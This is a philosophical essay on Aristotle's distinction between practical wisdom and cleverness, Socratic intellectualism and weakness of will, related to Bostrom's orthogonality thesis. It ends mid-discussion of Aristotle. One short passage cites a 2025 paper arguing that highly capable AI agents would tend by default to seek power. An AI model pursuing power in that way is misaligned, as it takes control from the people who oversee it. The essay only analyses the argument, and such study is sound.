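# Practical Wisdom, Cleverness and the Critique of Instrumental Reason

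## The question and the terms it needs

Practical wisdom is the ability to reason well about how to live and what to do. Aristotle gave the idea its classical form in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, around 350 BC. He held that nobody can be practically wise without being good, and he distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to reach whatever goal one has. From the eighteenth century on, philosophers and social theorists returned to this contrast in other terms. Immanuel Kant, the sociologist Max Weber, the Frankfurt School (a circle of German social theorists that included Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno) and the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre all asked whether reason can do more than work out means. The phrase "critique of instrumental reason" belongs to the Frankfurt School, but others made the complaint before them and outside their circle. More recently the question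 has come up in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), where much depends on whether a very capable machine would also judge well what to aim at.

A physician and a poisoner may plan equally well. Both know their drugs, work out the dose for the person in front of them, foresee what might go wrong and keep a second plan ready. Each could do the other's work just as well. The physician's patient recovers, and the poisoner's victim dies without anyone ever suspecting her. Kant uses this pair in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* to make a point about rules of skill. In this version, the poisoner also wants the death for its own sake, out of hatred, and never regrets it. What, if anything, is missing from her intelligence? The answer cannot be that crime ends badly for the criminal, because she gets what she wants and is never caught.

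### Means, ends and cleverness

An end is what someone aims at, and a means is whatever helps to bring it about. Two of Aristotle's opening examples of ends are health, the end of medicine, and victory, the end of generalship. Philosophers count more than tools and causes as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) also includes parts of the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, and things that remove obstacles to it, such as a vaccination against an illness that would spoil the school year.

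A final end is something wanted for its own sake and not as a means to something else, so the poisoner has to want the death itself. If she killed for an inheritance and the physician healed for a fee, both might have the same final end, say a comfortable old age, and they would differ only in what each was ready to do for it.

Instrumental reason is reasoning about which means serve a given end, without judging the end. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of a smoker who has decided to give up. It would be rational for him to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all. Way also points out that one ought not to take wicked or crazy means to an end, which complicates the natural thought that anyone who has an end ought to take the means to it. A poisoner's planning may be faultless, but it does not follow that she ought to carry out the plan.

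Cleverness (in Greek, *deinotes*) is Aristotle's name for the capacity to find and carry out what achieves any given aim, good or bad, so a physician and a poisoner can both have it. One English translation of the relevant book, *The Intellectual Virtues*, renders it as "the power of carrying out the means to any proposed end". Cleverness requires slightly more than instrumental reason, because a person might see which steps a plan involves and still be bad at taking them.

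Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the excellence of reasoning about how to live and act. A practically wise person deliberates well about the good life as a whole, not just parts of it such as health or strength. Aristotle says that such a person must also be clever, but that cleverness is not enough, since it is "impossible to be practically wise without being good". On his terms, the poisoner is clever but not practically wise, and the physician's skill at healing does not establish whether he is practically wise.

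The remaining term is "intelligence", and part of the disagreement is over what the word ordinarily means. Some would take it to mean cleverness, while others would hesitate to apply it without qualification to someone who devotes a fine mind to murder.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom avoided the difficulty in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by stipulating that "intelligence" would mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Since this is a decision about how to use the word within his argument, nobody can refute it by pointing out that people often mean something else. In Bostrom's sense the physician and the poisoner are equally intelligent, because the case was set up so that they have this skill equally.

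He then pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes on a graph, where each point represents a possible agent. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimal places of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible.

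Bostrom qualifies the thesis with "more or less" because a few combinations of intelligence and goal do look impossible. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only logical possibility. Bostrom states explicitly that it does not imply that designers could easily give a superintelligent system (one far beyond human ability) whatever goal they choose. The thesis is distinct from his arguments for it, some of which draw on David Hume.

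Bostrom deliberately keeps the word "rationality" out of his thesis because some philosophers take it to mean more than skill with means. One of his examples comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way on every day of the week, including Tuesdays while they are happening. But when the man plans ahead, he is indifferent to anything he will suffer on a Tuesday, so he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and needs only the weaker claim that the man is not necessarily unintelligent, since his planning could be impeccable.

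This matters to the debate on AI risk because many people expect wisdom and benevolence to come with intelligence, as they seem to in the people we usually call intelligent. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) describes this belief. If it were true, a machine much more intelligent than its makers would probably also be wiser, and there would be less reason to fear it. But if machine intelligence is what Aristotle called cleverness, more of it makes a machine better at reaching its goal without improving the goal.

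The thesis is still a premise in current work. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it to argue that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. According to the paper, if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, developers should not be extremely confident before deployment that their own agent will be an exception. This limited conclusion needs only the modest reading of orthogonality, on which intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

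### Four answers

There are at least four things one could say about the poisoner.

The conceptual claim is that judging ends well is part of what "intelligent" means. Someone who accepts it will call the poisoner cunning or skilful, but will call her intelligent only with a qualification, if at all.

The dependence claim is that bad ends or bad character weaken the ability to reason, even about means. Someone who accepts it will object that the case leaves out the effects of hatred. Sooner or later, they would say, hatred would lead the poisoner to misjudge whom she can trust or to see only the evidence that suits her, so the physician would be the better planner.

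The rationality claim is that an agent who reasons only about means is defective in reason, however clever it is. The poisoner never asked whether the death was worth bringing about, and asking such questions is part of what reason is for. (A poisoner who did ask, and decided that it was, would escape this charge as worded. One would need a further argument to show that she had reasoned badly about the answer.)

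On the separate-virtue view, wisdom is an excellence separate from intelligence, and a fully intelligent agent may lack it. The poisoner's intelligence is sound, but she lacks wisdom, much as a brilliant surgeon may lack courage.

These claims answer different questions and need different kinds of evidence, though they are easy to confuse because all of them express the thought that something is wrong with the poisoner. One can accept the rationality claim and reject the conceptual claim by saying that the poisoner is extremely intelligent and deeply unreasonable, and there is nothing odd about that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, of a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button fits perfectly with his other attitudes, but whether he ought to press it is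 another question. He ought to if reasons for action depend on what the agent desires, but presumably not if they depend on what is of value independently of his desires. The rationality claim depends on how disputes of this kind are resolved, so no study of how people use the word "intelligent" would settle it. Philosophers have not settled it either. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, still ask whether the norms of practical reasoning allow us to criticise our ends or are purely instrumental.

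Either the conceptual claim or the dependence claim can also be true without the other. Suppose that "intelligent" means only "good at finding means", and that malice slowly ruins people's judgement. Then the conceptual claim is false and the dependence claim is true. If instead the word includes good judgement about ends, but hatred leaves the poisoner's planning untouched, the conceptual claim is true and the dependence claim is false. A long record of wicked people who planned superbly to the end of their lives would be strong evidence against the dependence claim, but no evidence about what "intelligent" means.

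The separate-virtue view is harder to combine with the other claims. It is incompatible with the conceptual claim, because an agent that was fully intelligent in that sense would already judge ends well. It is compatible with the rationality claim if wisdom is an excellence of reason. It is also compatible with a mild dependence claim, on which bad character usually, but not necessarily, does some harm to reasoning.

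### Which answers contradict the thesis

Only the dependence claim can contradict the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it, and then only in a strong form.

The conceptual claim does not contradict the orthogonality thesis, though it appears to, because the thesis uses a stipulated meaning of "intelligence". If the ordinary word includes good judgement about ends, one can relabel Bostrom's axis "cleverness" and everything he said about it remains true. The conceptual claim is a problem for arguments that rely on the stipulated meaning in one step and the ordinary meaning in another. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the standard argument that AI could end the human species does this. In their reconstruction, its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is that any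 level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that the premise about control requires general intelligence of the human sort, which can reflect on its goals and revise them, while the premise about goals is true only of instrumental intelligence. They are willing to grant each premise in its own sense, but then the conclusion does not follow. Häggström (2021), in a reply, agreed that their reconstruction captures an important part of how many researchers think about the risk. If Müller and Cannon are right, their objection to that argument is serious, but it does not refute the orthogonality thesis itself.

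Bostrom had already allowed for the rationality claim. He writes that even if there are objective moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and be moved by, an agent might have flawless instrumental rationality and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. So a reader may think the paperclip machine profoundly irrational and still accept the thesis.

The separate-virtue view agrees with the orthogonality thesis, and some of its defenders use the thesis to support it. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, argues that intelligence is used to optimise a goal and wisdom to question whether the goal should be optimised at all, and proposes that engineers build wisdom into AI systems as a separate layer of control. Chang uses "wisdom" in an engineering sense and makes no claim about virtue. One of the paper's arguments is that intelligence does not imply wisdom, because if it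 did, the thesis would be false, and the thesis is true. This argument will not persuade anyone who already doubts the thesis. Accepting the thesis also does not commit anyone to the separate-virtue view, since a person who thinks there is no such thing as judging final ends well can accept orthogonality and deny that wisdom, so understood, exists.

The dependence claim is different because it concerns the skill that Bostrom stipulated. If bad ends necessarily limited how well any possible agent could plan, part of his graph would be empty and the thesis would be false. The thesis could still be true if bad ends only tend to cloud human judgement.

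A recent argument by Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, falls somewhere in between. Heylighen argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from text that people wrote, and that these values allow them to focus on what is relevant. An intelligence without values would face more possibilities than any physical computer could search. This resembles the dependence claim, but here reasoning is crippled by the lack of a rich set of values, not by bad ones. The poisoner has plenty of values in Heylighen's sense of systematic preferences. And a limit on what computers can physically do does not show that any combination of intelligence and goals is logically impossible. If the argument is sound, it does not refute Bostrom's thesis as stated, but it removes much of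 the reason to worry about it.

### A short chronology

In the early fourth century BC, a generation before the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Plato wrote the dialogues in which Socrates discusses whether virtue is knowledge. Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* began to appear in 1739, and Kant's *Fundamental Principles* followed in 1785. Weber gave his lecture "Science as a Vocation" in 1917 and died in 1920, before his *Economy and Society* came out. Horkheimer and Adorno wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in American exile during the Second World War and published it as a book in 1947, the year of Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason*. Two more central works, Jürgen Habermas's *Theory of Communicative Action* and MacIntyre's *After Virtue*, date from 1981. In 1985 Bernard Williams popularized the term "thick concept" for concepts, such as cruelty, that both describe and evaluate.

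In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on more than seventy definitions of intelligence to define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis in 2012 and repeated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Müller and Cannon's criticism and Häggström's reply appeared in 2021. Chang's paper is from June 2026 and Heylighen's is from that August.

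## Socrates on knowledge and virtue

In several of Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that nobody does wrong knowingly. Scholars call this view Socratic intellectualism. It holds that virtue is a kind of knowledge, so people do wrong out of ignorance, and someone without such ignorance would be good. Socrates wrote nothing himself, so "Socrates" here means the character in Plato's dialogues, as it does in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*. He mostly asks questions, and it is often hard to tell whether he believes a conclusion or only thinks that the other speaker has to accept it.

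### Everyone desires what they take to be good

In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), the young aristocrat Meno proposes that virtue is desiring honourable things and being able to get them. Socrates answers that the first half adds nothing to the definition, because everyone desires good things.

1. Some people seem to desire bad things. Each of them either believes that the thing is good or knows that it is bad.
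2. Those who believe that it is good are really desiring something good, and are wrong about whether this is it.
3. Those who know that it is bad know that it will harm them if they get it.
4. They also know that harm makes people miserable, in proportion to its size.
5. Nobody wants to be miserable.
6. So nobody desires a bad thing while knowing that it is bad.

Socrates concludes that the desire for good things "belongs to our common nature", so if one person is better than another, the difference must lie in ability.

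The argument depends mostly on its third step, where "bad" has to mean bad for the person who gets the thing. The poisoner knows that the death is bad for her victim, and the argument does not rule out her wanting it anyway. To rule that out, Socrates would have to show that the death is also bad for her.

The conclusion also nearly reduces virtue to cleverness. If everyone desires good things, virtue must be the ability to get them, and Meno's examples are health, wealth, gold, silver and public office. But Socrates gets him to agree that obtaining gold unjustly is vice, and that going without gold is virtue when one could get it only unjustly. So the ability to get what people ordinarily call good things is not enough, and the argument is incomplete without an account of what is really good for someone.

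### The art of measurement

Plato's *Protagoras*, in the same 1924 volume, contains a longer argument. Socrates remarks that most people think of knowledge as a slave that any passion can drag about. They claim that they often know what is best and could do it, but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. Socrates thinks this explanation is absurd.

1. Pleasure is the good and pain is the bad. When people call a pleasure bad, they mean that it leads to disease, poverty or other pains. When they call surgery or physical training good, they mean that it leads to pleasure or to relief from pain.
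2. Suppose that a man does something bad, knowing that it is bad, because pleasure overcomes him.
3. If pleasure is the good, one word can replace the other. The man does something bad, knowing that it is bad, because the good overcomes him.
4. The good that he gets cannot be worth the bad, or he would have made no mistake. It can fail to be worth it only by being smaller. So he accepts a larger bad in exchange for a smaller good.
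5. Nobody who is free to take the better of two options takes the one they think worse.
6. So the man was wrong about the sizes. What people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance.

Socrates explains this ignorance by comparing it to errors of eyesight. Things look larger when near and smaller when far, and he thinks the same is true of pleasures and pains that are near or distant in time. An art of measurement would correct for the distance.

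Suppose a man at a dinner is deciding whether to go on drinking. More wine would give him a pleasure of 10 tonight and a pain of 25 tomorrow. The true balance is 10 − 25 = −15, so he should stop. But because the pain is a day away, it looks to him like 6. He reckons 10 − 6 = +4 and drinks. A week earlier, the wine and the hangover would both have looked small, but in roughly their true proportion, and he would have judged the plan bad. The next morning he judges it bad again, so he has changed his mind twice without learning anything new about wine. Someone who had mastered measurement would have seen the 25 as 25 throughout, though in this case any estimate above 10 would have stopped him.

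On the popular account, the man sees the −15 and drinks anyway. Socrates can reply that nothing could move the man to do so, because he cares only about the balance of pleasure over pain. This reply depends on two assumptions. The first is that distance in time affects only how things look. A man might see the 25 accurately but care less about tomorrow, as Parfit's man does not care about future Tuesdays, and he would be making no error of measurement. The second is that there is a single scale of value. If the man also values honour, and no amount of pleasure equals it, then pleasure might draw him towards an act he thinks worse, and "overcome by pleasure" would no longer mean "overcome by the good".

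Socrates may not accept the single scale himself. In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. Lamb, 1925), he says that people should do pleasant things for the sake of the good, not the other way round. Scholars also dispute whether he accepts the conclusion of the *Protagoras*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he may be aiming it at Protagoras, who earns his living by teaching virtue and so needs virtue to be teachable.

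### Tyrants who do not do what they want

Polus, a teacher of rhetoric in the *Gorgias*, admires tyrants and orators because they can kill, rob or banish anyone they please. Socrates replies that they have the least power of anyone in the city, because they do what they think best but almost nothing that they wish to do.

Polus finds this monstrous. Socrates responds by distinguishing what people do from what they want. A patient swallows nasty medicine because he wants to be healthy, and a merchant faces the dangers of a sea voyage because he wants to be rich. In general, when people do one thing for the sake of another, they want the second thing, not the first. Killing and banishing are neither good nor bad in themselves, and people do them because they expect to be better off. So if a tyrant has a man put to death in the belief that he himself will be better off, and he is really worse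 off, he has done what he thought fit but not what he wanted. Polus has already agreed that power is good for whoever has it, so the ability to carry out one's own mistakes, which is not good for anyone, is not power.

The poisoner fits this analysis badly because she wants to kill as an end in itself, which Socrates assumes nobody does. He could reply that hatred makes the death seem part of her own good, so the general rule still applies to her. But the examples of the patient and the merchant do not support this claim about her psychology, since neither enjoys the means for its own sake.

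There is a more serious gap. Socrates says "though it is really worse", and in this passage he does not show that unjust killing is worse for the killer. His argument that ability and goodness go together therefore needs two premises:

- All desire aims at the agent's own good.
- The agent's own good requires virtue.

The first claim alone, that people pursue their own good when they know it, allows that a person's good might include a successful murder. The second alone, that wrongdoing damages the wrongdoer's own life, allows that a murderer might know this and not mind. If both are true, everyone has the same final end, and the tyrant and the poisoner have chosen bad means to it. Mistakes about ends become mistakes about means, and someone who reasoned perfectly about means would be good. Here faulty reasoning causes bad conduct, which is the reverse of the dependence claim. On both views,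 a wicked agent must have some weakness in its reasoning.

Socrates supports the second premise with an analogy to health. He argues that wrongdoing harms the soul as disease harms the body, and that the soul matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some scholars think this harm can only be ignorance and false judgement, some think it is a rupture in the order or unity of the soul, and others combine the two. The poisoner poses a problem for each of the first two readings. If the harm is just false judgement about what is good, then the claim that she has harmed herself assumes that she is wrong about what is good, which was the point at issue. If it is a rupture, one would expect some sign of inner conflict, but she is wholehearted and has no regrets. Socrates could reply that she might be divided without noticing, as people can be ill without feeling ill, but the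 analogy alone does not establish that she is.

### The best liar

Plato's short dialogue *Hippias Minor* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1926) seems to suggest the opposite. Hippias, a travelling teacher who boasts of his skill in almost everything, has been contrasting Homer's honest Achilles with his lying Odysseus. Socrates asks him about arithmetic. Hippias could say what three times seven hundred is faster than anyone, but he would also be the best at giving wrong answers. An ignorant man who wanted to lie might give the right answer, 2,100, by accident, while Hippias would never slip, because he knows which answer to avoid. So the person best able to tell the truth about numbers is also best able to lie about them, and Hippias agrees that the same is true of geometry and astronomy.

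In this argument, Socrates treats knowledge as a power for opposites. Someone who knows how to hit a target also knows how to miss it, and the knowledge does not determine which they will do. In his examples, a doctor who harms a patient on purpose is a better doctor than one who does it through incompetence, a runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who can go no faster, and an archer who misses deliberately is better than one who cannot help missing. Kant later illustrates the same idea with a physician and a poisoner.

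Socrates then applies this to justice. Justice must be a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both. In each case the more capable soul is more just, and when it does wrong, it does so voluntarily. So the person who does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Hippias refuses to accept this. Socrates says he cannot accept it either, though the argument seems for the moment to lead there, and the dialogue ends with both of them at a loss.

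*The Sage and the Sophist* reports O'Brien's interpretation that the words "if there be such a man" allude to the doctrine that nobody errs voluntarily. If there are no voluntary wrongdoers, the shocking conclusion is true of nobody. Stefou argues similarly in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?* that the just man refuses to do injustice because he does not want to. The other way to avoid the conclusion is to deny that justice is a skill, which is roughly what Aristotle did when he distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness.

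On the first way out, the just man has the power to do wrong but never uses it because he never wants to. His desire therefore keeps him good, and his knowledge only lets him identify what is good. So even on this defence of Socrates, knowledge makes people good only if they already want the right thing.

### Acting against one's better judgement

The best-known objection to Socrates' view is that people do act against what they know to be best. Translators render the Greek word for this, *akrasia*, as "incontinence" or "weakness of will". Aristotle says in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates' view "plainly contradicts the observed facts". He points out that the weak-willed man evidently does not think, before the passion takes hold, that he ought to act as he later does.

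This observation alone does not refute Socrates, because the man at the dinner also thought differently a week earlier. Aristotle explains such cases by distinguishing having knowledge from using it. A man may know that dry food is good for everyone, and that food of a certain kind is dry, yet fail to bring to mind that the food in front of him is of that kind. Strong passion can put people in a state like sleep, madness or drunkenness, in which they have knowledge but cannot use it. They may still say the right words, but this does not show that they are using their knowledge, since a drunk can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles and an actor can speak lines he does not mean. Aristotle concludes that Socrates' position seems in a way to be correct, since passion overpowers only the perception of the particular case and not knowledge in the full sense.

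The remaining disagreement is mostly about causes. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates holds that the drinker has misjudged the amounts of pleasure and pain involved, and that better measurement would cure him. Aristotle holds that appetite has stopped him from using knowledge he already had, and that he recovers it much as a drunk sobers up. Brickhouse and Smith, in *Socratic Moral Psychology* (2010), bring the two views closer together. They reject the usual reading, that Socrates gave emotions and appetites no part in causing wrongdoing, and argue that he thought they could lead people into error. If they are right, the drinker's thirst may explain why he underestimates the hangover.

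Another defence is that Socrates meant knowledge in a very demanding sense, which people who give in to temptation never have. This would make his claim easier to believe, but it does not fit the text. In the *Protagoras* he says that nobody who has "knowledge or thought" of a better course will take the worse one, so he also denies that people act against mere belief.

The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare defended that stronger claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), he argued that the function of a judgement such as "I ought to stop drinking" is to guide conduct. It can do this only if it implies a command to oneself, "let me stop", and anyone who sincerely accepts such a command obeys it if he can. So a person who goes on drinking either could not stop or did not really judge that he ought to, perhaps meaning only that other people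 would say he ought to.

J. L. Austin had described a case that seems to be neither. At a college dinner the ice cream comes in one segment per person, and Austin is tempted and takes two. He does not lose control of himself or snatch at the dish. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse", he wrote. Hare would have to say that Austin did not really think taking two was wrong, and the only evidence for this is that he took them.

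In 1970, Donald Davidson tried to keep what was attractive in the Socratic view while allowing for such cases. He accepted that people want more strongly to do what they judge better, and that they do what they want more when they believe they are free to choose. Together these principles seem to rule out weakness of will. Davidson's solution was to distinguish judging an action better in the light of all the reasons one has considered from judging it better unconditionally. Austin may make the first judgement about taking one segment without making the second. If he then takes more, he is irrational, but he breaks neither principle.

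Austin's case still looks like a good counterexample to the claim that nobody acts against their better judgement. But the poisoner is not weak-willed, since she does what she has decided to do. Hare's argument, even if it succeeded, would not show anything wrong with her, because it connects action with what a person judges best, and she may judge the murder best. Socrates still needs his second premise to get from that connection to goodness.

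### An agent with other desires

Socrates presents the first premise as a fact about people. He says in the *Protagoras* that pursuing what one thinks bad is "not in human nature", and in the *Meno* that we share the desire for good. An agent with a different nature might lack this desire. Bostrom imagines a machine that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. It would lack the desire if it had no concern for its own welfare, and it may not have any welfare to be concerned about.

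Socrates' argument needs "good" to mean the same thing in both premises, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true of the machine. A defender of Socrates could say that whatever an agent aims at is what it takes to be good. The first premise would then be true of every possible agent, including the machine, but "good" would mean little more than "aimed at", and there would be no reason to think that the machine's good requires virtue. If "good" means something more, such as happiness or the health of a soul, the second premise may well be true, but the first becomes a psychological claim that holds at most for creatures like us.

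The art of measurement would still be useful to the machine. If it overvalued a small heap of sand nearby and neglected a long beach further off, Socrates could correct its error the same way he corrects the drinker's, and the machine would then count more sand.

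## Aristotle on practical wisdom and cleverness

Aristotle agrees with Socrates that the virtues require a kind of knowledge, practical wisdom, but thinks they also require a good character, which knowledge alone does not provide. He argues for this at the end of Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he introduces cleverness to answer a puzzle about what practical wisdom is for.

Earlier in the same book, Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from philosophic wisdom (*sophia*), which is knowledge of the highest things in nature. He says Thales and Anaxagoras had philosophic wisdom because they knew remarkable and difficult things, but they did not know what was to their own advantage. The statesman Pericles had practical wisdom because he could see what was good for himself and for people in general. So Aristotle accepts that someone can have a great intellect without practical wisdom,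 and he does not suggest that Thales was wicked.

Aristotle also remarks that young people become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom requires knowledge of particular cases, which comes from experience. Someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, will be worse at making people healthy than someone who just knows that chicken is wholesome. The need for such knowledge separates practical wisdom from mathematics but not from cleverness, since a poisoner also has to know her particular drug and victim.

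### What use is practical wisdom?

Practical wisdom is knowledge of what is just, noble and good for human beings. Aristotle considers an objection that such knowledge is useless, whichever way one understands it:

- Suppose it is knowledge of what good people do. Having it does not make anyone more able to do those things, because they come from a good character. In the same way, nobody becomes healthier just by knowing medicine.
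- Suppose it is knowledge of how to become good. Good people do not need it, and everyone else can take advice from someone who has it. People who want to be healthy go to a doctor and do not study medicine themselves.

*Reason in Action in Aristotle*, a paper devoted to this chapter, traces the dilemma to an ambiguity in words like "healthy". A healthy complexion is a sign of health, while a healthy diet causes it. Likewise, "good actions" could mean actions that a good character leads to or actions that lead to a good character, and the objector has an argument to cover each reading.

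Aristotle first replies that practical wisdom would be worth having even if it produced nothing, because it is the excellence of one part of the soul. His longer reply starts from the fact that some people do just acts without being just. They obey the law unwillingly, act in ignorance, or have an ulterior motive. To act as a good person does, one must choose the act, and choose it for its own sake.

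This already makes the comparison with medicine look doubtful. A patient who takes her medicine only because she fears her doctor recovers as well as any other patient. But a man who repays a loan only because he fears the courts has not acted as a just man would, even though the lender gets his money back. So acting well depends partly on the agent's state. This does not yet show that the agent needs practical wisdom, since good motives might be enough.

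### The text on cleverness

Aristotle says that virtue makes the choice right, but a different capacity is responsible for what one does to carry it out. He then describes cleverness as the ability to do whatever leads to the target one has set, and to hit it (1144a23–28). Cleverness deserves praise if the target is noble, but if the target is bad, it is *panourgia*, which translators render as "smartness" or "knavery". Aristotle adds that practical wisdom is not the same as cleverness but does not exist without it.

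The word *deinotes* (cleverness) was not usually a compliment. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* cites a speech by the orator Antiphon in which the speaker asks his hearers to credit any point he puts well to his truthfulness and not his *deinotes*. Aristotle uses the word without this suggestion of trickery. He blames villains for their goals rather than for their cleverness, and he has a separate word for cleverness that serves a bad goal.

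Practical wisdom requires cleverness, so good values are not enough. Someone who sincerely wants to reconcile two quarrelling friends but makes the quarrel worse every time he tries is not practically wise.

Aristotle then argues that cleverness is not enough either:

1. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise of the form "since the end, that is, what is best, is such and such".
2. The truth about what is best is evident only to a good person.
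3. A practically wise person has to grasp the truth about what is best.
4. So nobody can be practically wise without being good.

Aristotle does not state the third step here, but it follows from Book 6's earlier account of practical wisdom as a state that grasps the truth about what is good or bad for human beings. He supports the second step only by saying that wickedness deceives people about the starting points of action, a large claim that needs its own evidence.

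The poisoner can reason in the form that the first step describes. She starts from the premise that her enemy's death is best, and works out the drug and the dose. Aristotle says that for the sake of argument the starting point can be anything we please. So he concludes that her premise is false, and that nobody who starts from a false premise about what is best is practically wise, however well they reason from it. This assumes that there is a truth about what is best. A reader who doubts that will think "practically wise" is just praise for clever people whose aims we share.

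### Deliberating correctly and deliberating well

Aristotle describes a case close to the poisoner's planning in the chapter of Book 6 on deliberation. A bad man may work out how to get what he wants and then get it. He has deliberated correctly, but has obtained a great evil for himself. Since deliberating well is a good thing, it must require more than this kind of correctness.

For Aristotle, good deliberation requires both a good end and the right way of reaching it. Suppose a man concludes that he should lend money to a friend because he thinks the friend is ill. The friend is in fact healthy but out of work, and does need the loan. The man has reached the right conclusion through a false premise, and Aristotle would not call this good deliberation. He would also not call it good deliberation if the man had taken far too long to reach the right conclusion.

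Aristotle allows that one can deliberate well with respect to a particular goal or to the goal of life as a whole. It is not clear that the poisoner does even the first, because when Aristotle discusses people who are practically wise in some particular respect, he requires the particular goal to be a good one. He would say that she deliberates correctly, but he might deny that she deliberates well in any sense.

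The bad man gets the great evil "for himself", so Aristotle seems to agree with Socrates that wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. But one could draw the same distinction between correct and good deliberation even if the evil fell entirely on other people.

### Mistakes on purpose

Aristotle answers the argument of the *Hippias Minor* that the person who does wrong voluntarily is the better one. He says that in a craft, someone who errs willingly is preferable to someone who cannot help it, but that in practical wisdom, as in the virtues, the person who errs willingly is worse.

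In Socrates' example, an archer who misses on purpose is no worse an archer for it. But a man who betrays a friend on purpose shows that he is not practically wise, and he would have a better defence if he had done it by mistake. Aristotle explains the difference by contrasting making with acting. The end of making is a separate product, as a house is the end of building, so a builder can have the skill without wanting the house. Good action, however, is its own end. Someone who knowingly acts badly does not have good action as an end, and having that end is part of practical wisdom.

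Aristotle does not apply this test to cleverness, but it would clearly give the same result as it does for a craft. Nobody would think the poisoner less clever for deliberately spoiling a dose.

Aristotle also says that people can forget a purely intellectual accomplishment but cannot forget practical wisdom. He gives no reason, though the remark makes sense if practical wisdom consists partly in caring about the right things. People forget a language they no longer speak, but they do not in the same way forget that they care about their children.

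### Clever people with weak wills

In Book 7 (1152a6–14), Aristotle says that a weak-willed man may be clever but cannot be practically wise, even though his decisions are good. His reasons are that a practically wise person has a good character, and that practical wisdom requires both knowing what to do and being able to do it. This makes it hard to believe that practical wisdom is simply cleverness together with a good end, a possibility the discussion so far has left open.

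Aristotle explains why people sometimes mistakenly think that a man can be both practically wise and weak-willed. Cleverness and practical wisdom are similar forms of reasoning with different purposes, so a clever man's reasoning can look like a wise man's. Aristotle compares the weak-willed man to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them, and the wicked man to a city that uses its laws but has wicked ones. The poisoner is like the city with wicked laws. She reliably acts on her decisions, which makes her more dangerous than a weak-willed person with the same hatred.

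On one view, the weak-willed man reasons and decides just as the virtuous person does, and differs only in his non-rational desires. As Jozef Müller points out in *Neither Virtue nor Vice*, the main difficulty for this view is that Aristotle reserves practical wisdom for the virtuous. If practical wisdom is knowledge of the good, and the weak-willed man has this knowledge, he should be practically wise. Since Aristotle denies this, either the man's knowledge is defective in some way or practical wisdom is more than knowledge. Aristotle's remark about being able to act points towards the second explanation.

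### Natural and full virtue

Aristotle next applies the contrast to character. Natural virtue is to virtue in the strict sense as cleverness is to practical wisdom, "not the same, but like it". People seem to be brave, fair or self-controlled from birth, and even children and animals have such dispositions. But without reason these dispositions can do harm, just as a strong body that moves without sight may fall heavily. A naturally fearless boy, for example, might dive into a flooded river after a hat. If he acquires reason, his disposition will be much the same, but it will now be courage.

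For Aristotle, natural virtue can develop into full virtue, and cleverness into practical wisdom, but neither can develop fully without the other. Practical wisdom requires virtue because only a good person sees what is best, and virtue requires practical wisdom because a good disposition is blind without it. This is his answer to the objection that good people have no use for practical wisdom. Without it, they would have only natural virtue and so would not be good in the strict sense.

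Aristotle also concludes that nobody can have full courage without full temperance, because the practical wisdom that full courage requires brings all the other virtues with it. Someone may, however, be naturally brave without being naturally temperate.

Aristotle can say that goodness and practical wisdom develop together, out of a natural virtue and a cleverness that people can have separately. This avoids an apparent circle in his account, in which people would have to be good before they could become practically wise, and practically wise before they could become good, so that nobody could become either. But on this account, teaching a clever villain more facts or better methods of calculation would not be enough to make him wise.

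The parallel is also not exact. Natural courage already inclines a child towards something good, and goes wrong only because the child cannot see what the situation calls for. Cleverness does not incline anyone towards anything, so a person who is merely clever lacks a reason to aim at one thing rather than another.

### The sister and her proud brother

Many interpreters find Aristotle's answer to the objector in chapter 13, where he argues that nobody can be good without practical wisdom. But then it is unclear why he argues in chapter 12 for the converse, that nobody can be practically wise without being good. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* proposes that chapter 12 extends practical wisdom beyond reaching good decisions to carrying them out well, which is also an exercise of reason.

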